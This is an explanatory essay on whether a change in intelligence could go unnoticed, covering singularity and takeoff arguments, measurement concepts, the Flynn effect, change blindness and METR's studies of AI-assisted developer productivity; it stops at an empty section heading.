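# Could a change in the nature of intelligence go unnoticed, and how would it be detected?

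## What an unnoticed shift in intelligence would be

A shift in intelligence is a lasting change in how much people, machines or the two together can do by thinking, how fast that capacity grows, what kind of thinking it is, or who or what does it. Psychologists look for such shifts in the test scores of successive generations, and AI researchers in the results of successive models. Much of the writing on the subject is about one imagined case, the arrival of machines that outthink people, and assumes that everyone would know when it had happened.

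To recognise a shift, a person must notice that something has changed and correctly identify the change. They can do one without the other, and they can have the data in view without recognising the shift. For example, a nurse may record a slowly rising temperature on every round but not identify it as a sign of infection.

### Four kinds of shift

The simplest shift is in level, meaning how much people can do. For example, a group of adults takes evening classes in Spanish, and by summer they can read a newspaper they couldn't understand in autumn.

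A shift in the rate of growth is easier to miss. Suppose one of the students has been learning ten new words a week, moves to Madrid, and then starts learning fifty. A test of her level on the day of the move would not reveal the change, because her vocabulary is no larger than it was the day before. Debates about the "singularity", the supposed point at which machine intelligence outgrows human understanding, concern this kind of change. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* treats the theory as fundamentally a claim about future growth rates. If y is the amount of some capacity, exponential growth means dy/dt = gy with a constant g, and a shift in the rate is a change in g. Under hyperbolic growth, g itself rises with y. If g = ky, for instance, then y = 1/(k(T − t)), which becomes infinite at the finite time T. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues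 (2026) identify hyperbolic growth as the one growth pattern that would produce a singularity in the mathematical sense, and add that in finite systems frictions usually turn it into an S-curve long before that point.

The kind of thinking can change while the answers stay the same. A child who works out 18 + 5 − 5 by adding and then subtracting gets 18, and so does a child who sees that the fives cancel. A teacher who marks only the answers cannot tell which method each child used, and a child may use the shortcut for a while before she can explain it. The switch may also have no clear date. Science News' *Learning in Waves* describes psychologist Robert Siegler's view that children's strategies overlap like waves, some rising while others fade, and that development seemed to happen in distinct steps in older studies because they averaged out this variety.

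Finally, the thinking can pass to someone or something else. A driver who used to plan her route from a map now follows her phone. With the phone, her routes are as good as before, perhaps better, but her own planning skill may have fallen. An observer therefore has to decide first whether to measure the intelligence of the driver alone or of the driver and phone together.

### How noticing can fail

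Sometimes no data show the change, either because nobody kept records or because the records could not capture it. For example, if all the pupils in a school already get full marks on an arithmetic test, that test cannot show any further improvement.

In other cases the change is visible in the data, but nobody classes it correctly. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave an early description of this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He observed that better networks and computer interfaces already amplified human intelligence, though in most cases their developers didn't recognise this. They knew what they had built but classed it as office equipment. Vinge thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence.

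A few people may also recognise a shift without its becoming common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Ten colleagues can each conclude privately that a new program does half their work, and each can keep quiet because the other nine seem unworried. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms turns on this gap between private and common knowledge.)

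People may also recognise the shift, talk about it openly, and do nothing. This is strictly a failure to act, but it belongs with the others because an outsider or a later historian can easily mistake it for ignorance. These failures need different remedies, since better records will not help a firm that already knows its training scheme is obsolete, and a public announcement will not help people who have the wrong concept.

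### The assumption that everyone would see it

The idea that the transition would be unmistakable dates from the first years of computing. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this passage in a timeline of early arguments. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed a mechanism. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further increase in cost, "the baby Newton and better". People would teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and an "explosive development in science" would follow.

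Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper usually dated 1965, gave the argument its lasting form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition implies that people would be communicating with the machine and would know what it was.

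Vinge described an even more dramatic onset. The change might come "perhaps in the blink of an eye", faster than any earlier technical revolution, and it might seem as if all our artefacts had suddenly woken up. He allowed that the triggering event could surprise even the researchers responsible, but to be surprised they would have to notice it, and he never suggested that the singularity itself might go unnoticed. In the same essay he observed that intelligence amplification can go unrecognised, and he counted it as another route to the singularity, but he did not connect this observation to his account of the onset.

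Tests of machine intelligence rest on a similar expectation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and tries to tell which is which. A machine takes the place of one player, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as when both players are human. A human judges a known candidate at a known time, so the test would not detect an intelligent machine that nobody had entered.

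The transition would be that visible only if it happened suddenly and in public, and if people already had a concept for it. We can't safely assume that any of these conditions would hold.

The evidence leans against a sudden shift but doesn't settle the matter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that large jumps have been rare and that specific proposals for how one might arise look unlikely. The arguments for a jump that it finds most compelling are about thresholds, such as a degree of coherence in reasoning that might unlock many abilities at once. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, is a partial precedent because it starts to help only in models above a certain size. But aggregate performance with the technique improves smoothly, and the threshold is only the point where it overtakes the ordinary method. The blog Planned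 Obsolescence, writing when GPT-4 was current, described how even Good's feedback loop could run gradually. Researchers hand a small share of their work to existing models, which makes the next models a little easier to build. Those models take on a larger share, and each round goes faster than the last. Such an explosion would have no clear starting date and would begin well before any single machine met Good's definition.

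Kevin Kelly's 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, goes furthest in arguing that such a shift would not be visible. Kelly makes two arguments of unequal strength. One is mathematical: an exponential curve on an ordinary scale seems to shoot upwards wherever the chart ends, so anyone plotting the same trend in 1800 would have drawn an equally alarming graph. He is right, and a steep-looking chart is therefore not evidence of a shift. But a change in the growth rate would still show on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line and a change in the rate bends it.

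Kelly also claims that such transitions are "completely imperceptible" from within. He imagines a caveman trying to tell his friends that they are talking, which he thinks would be impossible because the speakers would not yet have the means to perceive what they were doing. No documented case supports this analogy. And if the claim were true, Kelly could not recognize the transition that he calls real and coming, since he is writing from inside it. A more defensible claim is that a change can look continuous to those who live through it and abrupt to those who come after.

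Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that the metaphor had always referred to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see, rather than to a point of infinity. But this image helps Kelly, because in general relativity a traveller who crosses the horizon of a large enough black hole meets nothing there to mark the spot. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". *Will AI kill us all* (2026) quotes this remark and asks whether it is true. Either the takeoff had started without general recognition, or a prominent observer had reported a change that had not happened.

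The shift might not become public either. Researcher Paul Christiano's well-known definition of a slow takeoff is that economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Anyone could follow that in published statistics. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that economic growth and AI capability may not rise together. If systems improve quickly inside laboratories but spread slowly outside them, outsiders see little of the gains until the companies decide to deploy. Some people would then recognise the shift early, but it would remain far from common knowledge.

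The need for a concept is the easiest to overlook. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that anyone who defines intelligence as biological cannot class any machine as intelligent. Such a person could see even a very large shift only as an enhancement of human intelligence by non-biological means. A large quantitative advantage will not settle the question, because computers have long been far better than people at heavy calculation and few regard that as intelligence. Turing considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. He called it "a very strong one" and replied only that it would not apply to a machine that played the imitation game well. Passing his test can therefore support the conclusion that a machine thinks, but a machine that fails the test, or never takes it, may still think in some way of its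 own.

### A fact, or a verdict

Views also differ on what kind of thing an unnoticed shift is. On one view, it is a fact that holds whether or not anyone recognizes it, like a change in sea level. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score as their guide, which defines an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. In symbols, the score of an agent π is the sum over tasks μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where V is the agent's expected reward in the task and K is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The formula doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, so the best machine's score could double without anyone noticing.

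Nobody can compute the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding K, and Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the definition literally. The definition also puts intelligence on a continuum. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all of them. They deliberately leave both thresholds rough. So even on the factual view, the date when machines became generally intelligent depends partly on where people draw the line.

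On the other view, whether something is intelligent depends partly on whether competent judges would call it intelligent. Turing wrote in 1948 that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person might find a machine intelligent and another might not, because the second had worked out its rules. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, takes such remarks to mean that Turing thought intelligence was response-dependent, as many philosophers think colour is. On this account, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game, just as a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Two older, competing readings, that the game tests the machine's behaviour or that it gathers evidence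 about its inner workings, fit the factual view better. Proudfoot has a good argument against the behavioural reading: the game scores the interrogator's response, which is a roundabout way to test a machine's behaviour.

On the response-dependent view, a shift in intelligence can still go unnoticed, because intelligence depends on how judges would respond in the right conditions. A red coat in a dark wardrobe is still red, and a machine that would convince an average interrogator qualifies as intelligent even if no interrogator has met it. Unnoticed shifts would be impossible only if intelligence were whatever people currently think it is, and Turing dismissed as absurd the idea of settling the matter by a Gallup poll. The response-dependent view does rule out a shift that competent judges would fail to recognise even after a fair look, while the factual view allows both kinds of shift.

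Turing made separate forecasts about what machines would be able to do and how people would describe it. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated opinion and the use of words would have changed enough for people to speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction. Either prediction could come true without the other. This is one reason people who accept the same test results can still disagree about whether AGI exists. They have much less room to disagree about how well a system performs on stated tasks, or how fast its performance is improving.

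### Terms for measuring a change

A baseline is the earlier level against which we judge a change. If a translator records her daily output and it stays around eight pages, her baseline is eight pages a day. For something that was already growing, the baseline is the earlier growth rate. Choosing a baseline can take some care. People become more capable with newer tools, so a human standard would keep moving unless the technology were fixed. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010.

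On 1 March the translator starts dictating instead of typing, and from then on she averages ten pages a day. That date is the change point, the moment when the process that produces the data changes. The figures may not look different at first, because her output varies from day to day.

If she can first justifiably say on 20 March that her output has risen, the detection delay is nineteen days. The delay runs from the change point to when the evidence supports the claim, so a lucky guess on 3 March does not shorten it. Delays may be long in AI because some forces speed progress up and others slow it down, and the difference between them, according to Genewein and colleagues, is hard to measure reliably at the onset.

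A false alarm is a report of a change when none has happened. The translator would have raised one in January if she had announced a lasting improvement after a single good week. She can shorten the delay by requiring less evidence, but she will then raise more false alarms.

AI researchers add two measures. One is a capability index, which combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. Models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared on the same scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

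A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may take far less than an hour, or more.

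## A rise in test scores that went unrecognised for decades

Scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, but hardly anyone knew until the 1980s. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who taught political studies at the University of Otago in New Zealand. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn reported similar rises in almost 30 nations, every country he had data for. People could not have learned of the rise from their own results, because an IQ is a comparison with others of the same age and period.

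### How norming hides a general rise

A raw score on an IQ test, say 34 questions right out of 50, means little by itself. To give it a meaning, the publisher first tries the test on a large sample that represents the population, a step psychologists call norming. The publisher then sets the scale so that average performance in each age group gets an IQ of 100, and one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) is worth 15 points. For a raw score x,

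IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m)/s,

where m is the sample's mean and s its standard deviation.

After a couple of decades the publisher replaces dated questions and norms the new edition on a fresh sample. Suppose that by then everyone could get d more questions right. Each person's score and the sample's average would both be d higher, so the difference between them, which determines the person's IQ, would be unchanged, and the average IQ would again be 100.

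A hypothetical 50-question test illustrates the size of the effect. The test stays the same while the norms change. The 1947 sample gets 30 questions right on average and the 1972 sample gets 34, with a standard deviation of 7.5 both times.

| Questions right | IQ on the 1947 norms | IQ on the 1972 norms |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 108 | 100 |
| 30 | 100 | 92 |
| 19 | 78 | 70 |

*Searching for Justice* (Flynn, 1999) describes children who averaged 100 on the revised Wechsler test for children, with norms from 1972, and 108 on the original, with norms from 1947 and 1948. At that rate, an average child in 1972 would have scored higher than about 70 per cent of the children of 1947.

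The norms stay fixed between revisions while people's performance improves, so average scores rise until the next edition resets them to 100. A school psychologist still using the 1947 norms in 1972 would have found that the average child scored 108, and could easily have concluded that her school had bright pupils.

Out-of-date norms matter most near a cut-off. An IQ of 70 is the traditional threshold for intellectual disability, and on a normal curve about 2.3 per cent of people fall below it. Scored against the old norms, only about 0.6 per cent of children in 1972 would have fallen below it. Graham (2001), citing a later paper by Flynn, reports that the number of children officially classed as intellectually disabled fell from 8.8 million in 1947 to 2.6 million in 1972. The 1947 figure is hard to believe, since it would be around a fifth of all American children at the time, but obsolete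 norms would produce a fall to about a third or a quarter. A child could therefore miss out on special help because the test publisher had drawn its sample too long ago.

### How the rise came to light

Parts of the evidence were in print long before anyone put them together. In 1948 the psychologist Read Tuddenham compared American soldiers of the two world wars and found that those in the second did much better on an army test. In 1982 Richard Lynn reported that average IQ in Japan was rising relative to the United States. According to Flynn, several scholars had found gains before him but tended to attribute them to a particular group, nation or kind of test.

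James Flynn noticed the rise while working on something else, and said his inference owed more to accident than to insight. In 1981 he was studying American armed forces tests and wanted to know whether they correlated with ordinary IQ tests, so he went through the manuals of the two leading families of test, the Wechsler and the Stanford-Binet. He didn't find what he was looking for, but every manual had a table of results for people who had taken both the publisher's new test and an older one. In every table, the group had scored higher on the older test.

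The publishers had printed these tables to show that the new test correlated highly with its predecessor. A correlation measures whether the people who do best on one test also do best on the other. If you add eight points to everyone's score on the older test, the correlation stays the same. So the publishers could confirm that the correlation was high and pass over the difference in averages a few columns away, which they did not recognise as a general rise.

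Flynn sent his evidence to the *Harvard Educational Review*, whose editor and reader found it fragmentary and unconvincing. Their response was reasonable, since he had only a handful of tables, and it led him to look for every study in which the same people had taken two or more of these tests. He eventually found 73 studies covering 7,500 people aged 2 to 48. Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect* cites his 1984 paper as showing that mean IQ rose 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.30 points a year. Flynn found that the rate was roughly uniform over time and similar at all ages. In a later account, he specified that the people who gained were white Americans.

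The finding was hard to reconcile with American high-school students' results on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which colleges use for admissions. Those results had been getting worse in the last two decades of that period. Other scholars later disputed the decline, but none found an improvement nearly as large as the rise in IQ. Flynn could not see how students could be getting so much brighter without learning more in school.

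The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of general intelligence, or g (the common factor behind people's tendency to perform similarly across different mental tests), told Flynn what evidence would persuade him. He wanted samples with no selection bias, such as those from the mass testing of men called up for military service. Each generation should take the same test, and the comparison should use raw scores. The people tested should be old enough to have reached their peak, in case children were merely maturing earlier. The evidence should also include tests that depend little on schooling, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person picks the missing piece of a grid of patterns. Jensen thought such tests were the purest measures of g and would show no gains. Flynn also expected the gains on them to be negligible.

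Military records could meet all these conditions. In November 1984 a Dutch researcher sent Flynn data showing that Dutch men had made enormous gains in a single generation. By 1987 Flynn had results from 14 nations, and the largest gains were on tests like Raven's. The best data covered nearly all young men in the Netherlands, Belgium, Israel and Norway between 1952 and 1982. Scores rose by 18 to 20 points in one generation in three of these countries, while in Norway they rose at a similar rate until 1968 and more slowly after that. Flynn recalls that the result "staggered" both him and Jensen. Because Jensen had set out his conditions before seeing the data, he could not easily explain the result away as poor sampling or better schooling.

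Giangrande (2021) explains two ways to show the rise in scores. One group can take an old and a new version of a test, each scored on its own norms, or successive generations can take the same version. Either the people or the test must stay the same. A researcher with only the average IQ from each period, scored on that period's norms, could not have found the rise, however many people had taken the tests.

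Americans' test scores had been rising since at least 1932, and Flynn's paper appeared in 1984. Detection delay ends when the evidence would justify the claim, whether or not anyone makes it, so it covers only part of those 52 years. Tuddenham's comparison was already suggestive in 1948, but there was too little evidence until a few manuals with such tables were in print. After that, someone could have compared the tables, which were in books that psychologists used every week.

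### Had people become more intelligent?

Flynn doubted that the higher scores meant higher intelligence. His best argument was to take the scores at face value and work out what they implied about earlier generations. British researchers gave Raven's test to people aged 25 to 65 in 1942 and again to people of the same ages in 1992, covering birth years from 1877 to 1967. Nine-tenths of the people born in 1877 scored in the range of the bottom 5 per cent of those born in 1967, which corresponds to an IQ below 75. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because performance on Raven's falls with age, and the people born in 1877 were 65 when they took the test, while those born in 1967 were 25. Even so, Flynn thought any figure below 70 per cent would be difficult to defend. Jensen had written that someone with an IQ of 75 might be a keen baseball fan and still be vague about the rules. Flynn therefore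 asked whether 70 per cent of late-Victorian Britons would have been unable to understand cricket even if it had been their main interest.

They surely could have. The argument shows that an IQ of 75 on modern norms doesn't mean the same thing in someone born in 1877 as in someone born in 1967, but it leaves open whether some narrower ability had grown.

Flynn's other argument, that teachers would have noticed if their students had become so much more intelligent, is less convincing. He imagines a woman with an IQ of 110 who taught in the Netherlands for thirty years while scores on Raven's rose by 20 points. In 1952 she would have been brighter than three-quarters of her senior students. By 1967 they would have been her equals, and by 1982 three-quarters of them would have been brighter than she was. Flynn had noticed his own students getting taller than he was, but he doubted that Dutch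 teachers had noticed theirs getting brighter than they were. But anyone can compare heights at a glance, whereas teachers do not take Raven's test alongside their pupils and may adjust their idea of a normal pupil a little every year, so intelligence could have risen without their noticing.

The pattern of the gains across tests is more informative. In Flynn's international data, scores rose about 18 points per generation on Raven's, between 9 and 18 on the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests, and about 9 on purely verbal tests. Gains on the Wechsler subtests for arithmetic, general information and vocabulary were small or nil, at least in English-speaking countries. The largest gains, perhaps 20 points per generation, were on the Wechsler subtest called Similarities, which asks how two things are alike. Asked about a hammer and a saw, a person may reply that a carpenter needs both, but the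 test gives more credit for answering that both are tools.

Flynn attributes the rise in scores mainly to a change in how people think. In his lecture *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, he suggested that people's intelligence in 1900 was "anchored in everyday reality". In his account, later generations learned from science to apply abstractions, logic and hypothetical cases to formal problems, and since 1950 they have become better at solving problems on the spot without a previously learned rule. Someone who sorts tools by their use may be able to sort them by category, but it doesn't occur to him that anyone would want that. The account fits the pattern of gains well and explains why the people in Flynn's cricket argument could have followed the game. But he fitted it to results that were already known, which counts against it somewhat.

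*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015), the largest synthesis, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost 4 million people from 1909 to 2013. It confirmed that fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose faster than crystallised intelligence, which draws on knowledge already acquired. The estimated gains were 0.41 IQ points a year for fluid intelligence, 0.21 for crystallised intelligence and 0.28 for whole-test IQ. Gains were larger in adults than in children, and they had shrunk in more recent decades. The rise in crystallised intelligence means that the effect was not confined to puzzles, but it is unclear how much of either rise was a change in ability.

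### When the same score means something else

To separate a change in ability from a change in the test, psychologists check whether the test has measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two generations if people of equal ability have the same expected score regardless of generation.

The usual check starts from a model of each part of the test, or subtest. A person's score on a subtest is

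X = τ + λθ + noise,

where θ is the person's ability, with the earlier generation's average set at zero. The loading λ is the number of points that one unit of ability adds, and the intercept τ is what a person with θ = 0 can expect to score. If the test is invariant, τ and λ are the same in both generations (strictly, the noise must be equally large too). Only a change in θ can then raise the average score. If average ability goes up by Δ, each subtest must go up by λΔ, so the subtests that depend most on ability must show the largest gains.

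The table uses made-up numbers for three subtests. The third column gives the gains expected on an invariant test if average ability had risen by half a unit, and the last column gives the gains a researcher finds.

| Subtest | Loading λ | Gain if ability rose by 0.5 | Gain found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Similarities | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Matrices | 4 | 2 | 4 |

No value of Δ fits the last column. The scores on Similarities and Matrices imply that ability rose by a whole unit, but the Vocabulary scores imply that it didn't rise at all. τ may have gone up for two of the subtests. Perhaps primary schools now hand out pattern puzzles and ask children to sort things into categories, so that a child of the same ability gets four more points. Alternatively, the subtests may depend on two different abilities, only one of which has grown. Researchers therefore usually try a model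 with several abilities before concluding that the test itself has changed.

Wicherts and colleagues (2004) applied this approach to the Flynn effect using multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. This method fits the model to two generations at once and tests whether it still fits when both must share the same loadings and intercepts. If it does, gains in the underlying abilities can account for the gains in scores. They concluded that the loadings and intercepts were not all the same across generations, so at least part of the rise comes from a change in how people's scores relate to their abilities.

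Later studies of the Wechsler tests had similar results. Beaujean (2014) cautioned that a difference in raw averages is only prima facie evidence about the size and nature of the effect, because test questions can change their properties over time without any change in ability. *To g or Not to g?* examined 1,187 American children who took one of three editions of the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999. Their IQs clearly rose, but the gain on each subtest was not strictly proportional to its loading on g. Non-verbal subtests gained more than their loadings predicted, and verbal subtests gained less. Comparing editions of the test showed larger gains on the non-verbal subtests, while comparing birth cohorts showed modestly larger gains on the verbal ones.

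None of this shows that ability stayed the same, but because invariance failed, a 14-point rise in IQ can't be read as an equal rise in intelligence. The evidence supports a more limited claim, that people became much better at certain abstract tasks, partly through familiarity with that way of thinking, while their skill with words and arithmetic changed far less. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) similarly concludes that younger generations outperform older ones on standard measures, but that this does not make them "smarter" in practice.

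### Causes, and the reversal

The rise in scores probably had several causes. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) lists better nutrition around birth, access to medical care and better schooling as the causes that researchers propose most often. Lynn thought nutrition could explain at least 15 points over fifty years. Other psychologists suggested computers and video games, but Flynn pointed out that scores on Raven's were rising fast before television, and that Similarities, where the gains were largest, uses only words. He also ruled out practice at taking tests. He argued that if schools had taught children to solve problems in general, that would count as a gain in g, and it would still be puzzling that achievement had not risen with it.

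All these causes are environmental, but they are compatible with twin studies that find a large genetic influence on IQ, because those studies compare people of the same generation, who share its schools and food. Flynn proposed that genetic differences dominate within a generation because they come to be matched with powerful environments, as when a child with a slight natural advantage gets more practice and better teaching. When those environments improve for everyone, scores can rise without any genetic change.

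The rise has since stopped or reversed in some places. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise*, a meta-analysis from 2010, reports that Danish scores rose from the early 1960s, peaked in the early 1990s and then fell, with signs of stagnation in Norway and Sweden. Falling scores might only reflect a change in the mix of families, for example if lower-scoring families were having more of the children. In 2018 the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this with Norwegian conscription records. They compared brothers and found both the earlier rise and the later decline within families, which a change in the mix of families could not produce. The comparison points to something in the environment that differed between older and younger brothers, though it doesn't identify what.

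More recent results are mixed. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found a decline in figural reasoning among German secondary-school students. Their comparison passed the test of invariance, so this decline is better evidence of a change in ability than many of the famous gains were. However, it covers only ten years, and the last of these include the pandemic school closures. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities grew weaker, so a high score on one kind of task became a poorer guide to a person's score on another. Someone who tracked only the average score would have missed this change.

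Researchers recognised the Danish decline within about two decades, much sooner than they had recognised the American rise. By then they had a name for rising scores and reason to expect that the rise might end, and Danish conscripts had been taking the same test for years.

### How far the case carries over

The Flynn effect shows that a large change in measured intelligence can go unnoticed for decades by almost everyone, including the professionals who measure it. It is a poorer guide to other shifts because it was slow. The average rose by 0.3 points a year, or a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is far less than the difference between two classes in the same school. A change a hundred times as fast would be harder to miss amid the ordinary variation between people.

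The rise in scores also had mild effects. Flynn looked for a matching surge in school achievement or patented inventions and did not find one. People had no practical reason to ask whether they had become better at matrix puzzles. They would notice the effects of a shift that transformed what firms could produce or what scientists could discover, even if they misidentified the cause.

The American rise was already under way in the earliest of Flynn's data and continued at about the same rate throughout, so it doesn't show how to spot the moment when growth speeds up. Going back to an old test revealed the rise, but this method works only if the test still has room for higher scores. Benchmarks for AI models often lose that room within a few years.

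## Why people living through a change miss it

Published IQs didn't show the rise in test scores because of norming. But most parents, teachers and employers never looked at a test manual, so norming doesn't explain why so few of them suspected anything. Flynn thought they had little to notice, and he may have been right, but people can also miss a large change that happens in front of them.

### Slow changes

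In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed people photographs in which one object took 12 seconds to appear or disappear. In one, the chimney of a house faded away. The viewers knew that something would change and only had to click on where it happened. They found 64 per cent of the changes, while other viewers found 97 per cent when the change was instant. For objects that changed colour, the figures were 31 per cent for slow changes and 92 per cent for instant ones. Some of the successes were probably luck, because people who saw only a still picture and guessed which object might vanish were right 16 per cent of the time.

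The size of the change made no reliable difference. A sudden change attracts attention, but viewers could see a slow one only if they happened to be attending to the part of the picture that was changing.

In another version, viewers saw the original picture for 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture. They found 41 per cent of the colour changes, more than when they could watch the colour change. Simons and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who expected an interruption memorised the picture, while people who watched it continuously assumed they would notice any change. One woman in a pilot study decided on her own to study the picture at the start and then shut her eyes until the film was over. Flynn similarly compared tests from two dates and ignored everything in between.

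These experiments lasted seconds, and someone who misses a fading chimney might well notice it was gone after living opposite for a week. Psychologists call such failures change blindness. Simons and Rensink (2005) also warned against common misconceptions about it, such as the idea that missing a change proves the viewer has forgotten the earlier scene. She may remember it but never compare it with the later one.

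A change that takes decades is also harder to notice because the people who remember the earlier state retire or die. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists in his field took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. If a stock shrinks by 20 per cent in each of four successive careers, no scientist ever reports a loss of more than 20 per cent, but by the end 59 per cent of the fish have gone.

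Pauly offered an argument and some anecdotes but no measurements. Ten years later, researchers interviewed three generations of fishers in the Gulf of California, and the oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. That gap is probably too large to come only from older fishers exaggerating how plentiful fish were when they were young.

Baselines can shift in the same way when things improve. Someone who learned to program in 2024 may see software that writes code as normal and count only later improvements as change. But this kind of shift happens as new people replace earlier ones, so it can't explain why anyone would miss a change that takes only a few years.

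### Misjudging one's own work

People can misjudge even a fast change, including its effect on work they do every day. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who had each worked for years on a large open-source project, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

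The researchers estimated the percentage change in working time,

S = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1,

so that an S of −50 per cent would mean that AI halved the time. The developers predicted −24 per cent. The result was +19 per cent, which means that AI slowed them down. When the study was over, they estimated that AI had saved them 20 per cent. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they believed they had needed 80 minutes with it, when the true figure was 119. Outside experts did no better: economists predicted a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

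Weeks of experience had barely changed the developers' minds, possibly because nobody does the same task twice. A developer who has just finished a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it.

The slowdown was measured in early 2025 in an unusual group of developers. They knew their code extremely well and worked to strict standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor, the main AI tool in the study, before. Becker and colleagues said that AI might be useful in other settings and that later models might help even in this one. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, had already found that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21 per cent faster on a set task, though with a wide margin of error. The gap between belief and measurement is the more important result, and it is fairly robust. Even at the bottom of the confidence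 interval, AI made the tasks take 2 per cent longer, far from the 20 per cent saving the developers believed they had made.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement from August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
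| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could hardly say how long each task had taken. Since the missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, METR thinks the true gain was larger than the figures in the table. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, estimates a speed-up of 5 to 25 per cent, depending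 on the context.

So the baseline, work without AI, was disappearing just as the tools seemed to be improving. Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on the kind of judgement that was wrong in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. For three questions about the value of the work rather than its speed, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but isn't important to the project.

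There are good reasons to suspect these answers are too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could look at public work by two of them and were confident both had overstated their gains. But nobody knows how much to subtract from the typical answer. The trial with 16 developers is the only study METR knows of that compared beliefs with measurements for the same people and the same quantity.

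METR believes that experienced developers probably got more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. If so, AI may have gone from slowing them down to speeding them up, while they thought the whole time that it made them faster. Someone reading their reports might have seen the speedup grow, but couldn't have told when it began.

### Waiting for one another

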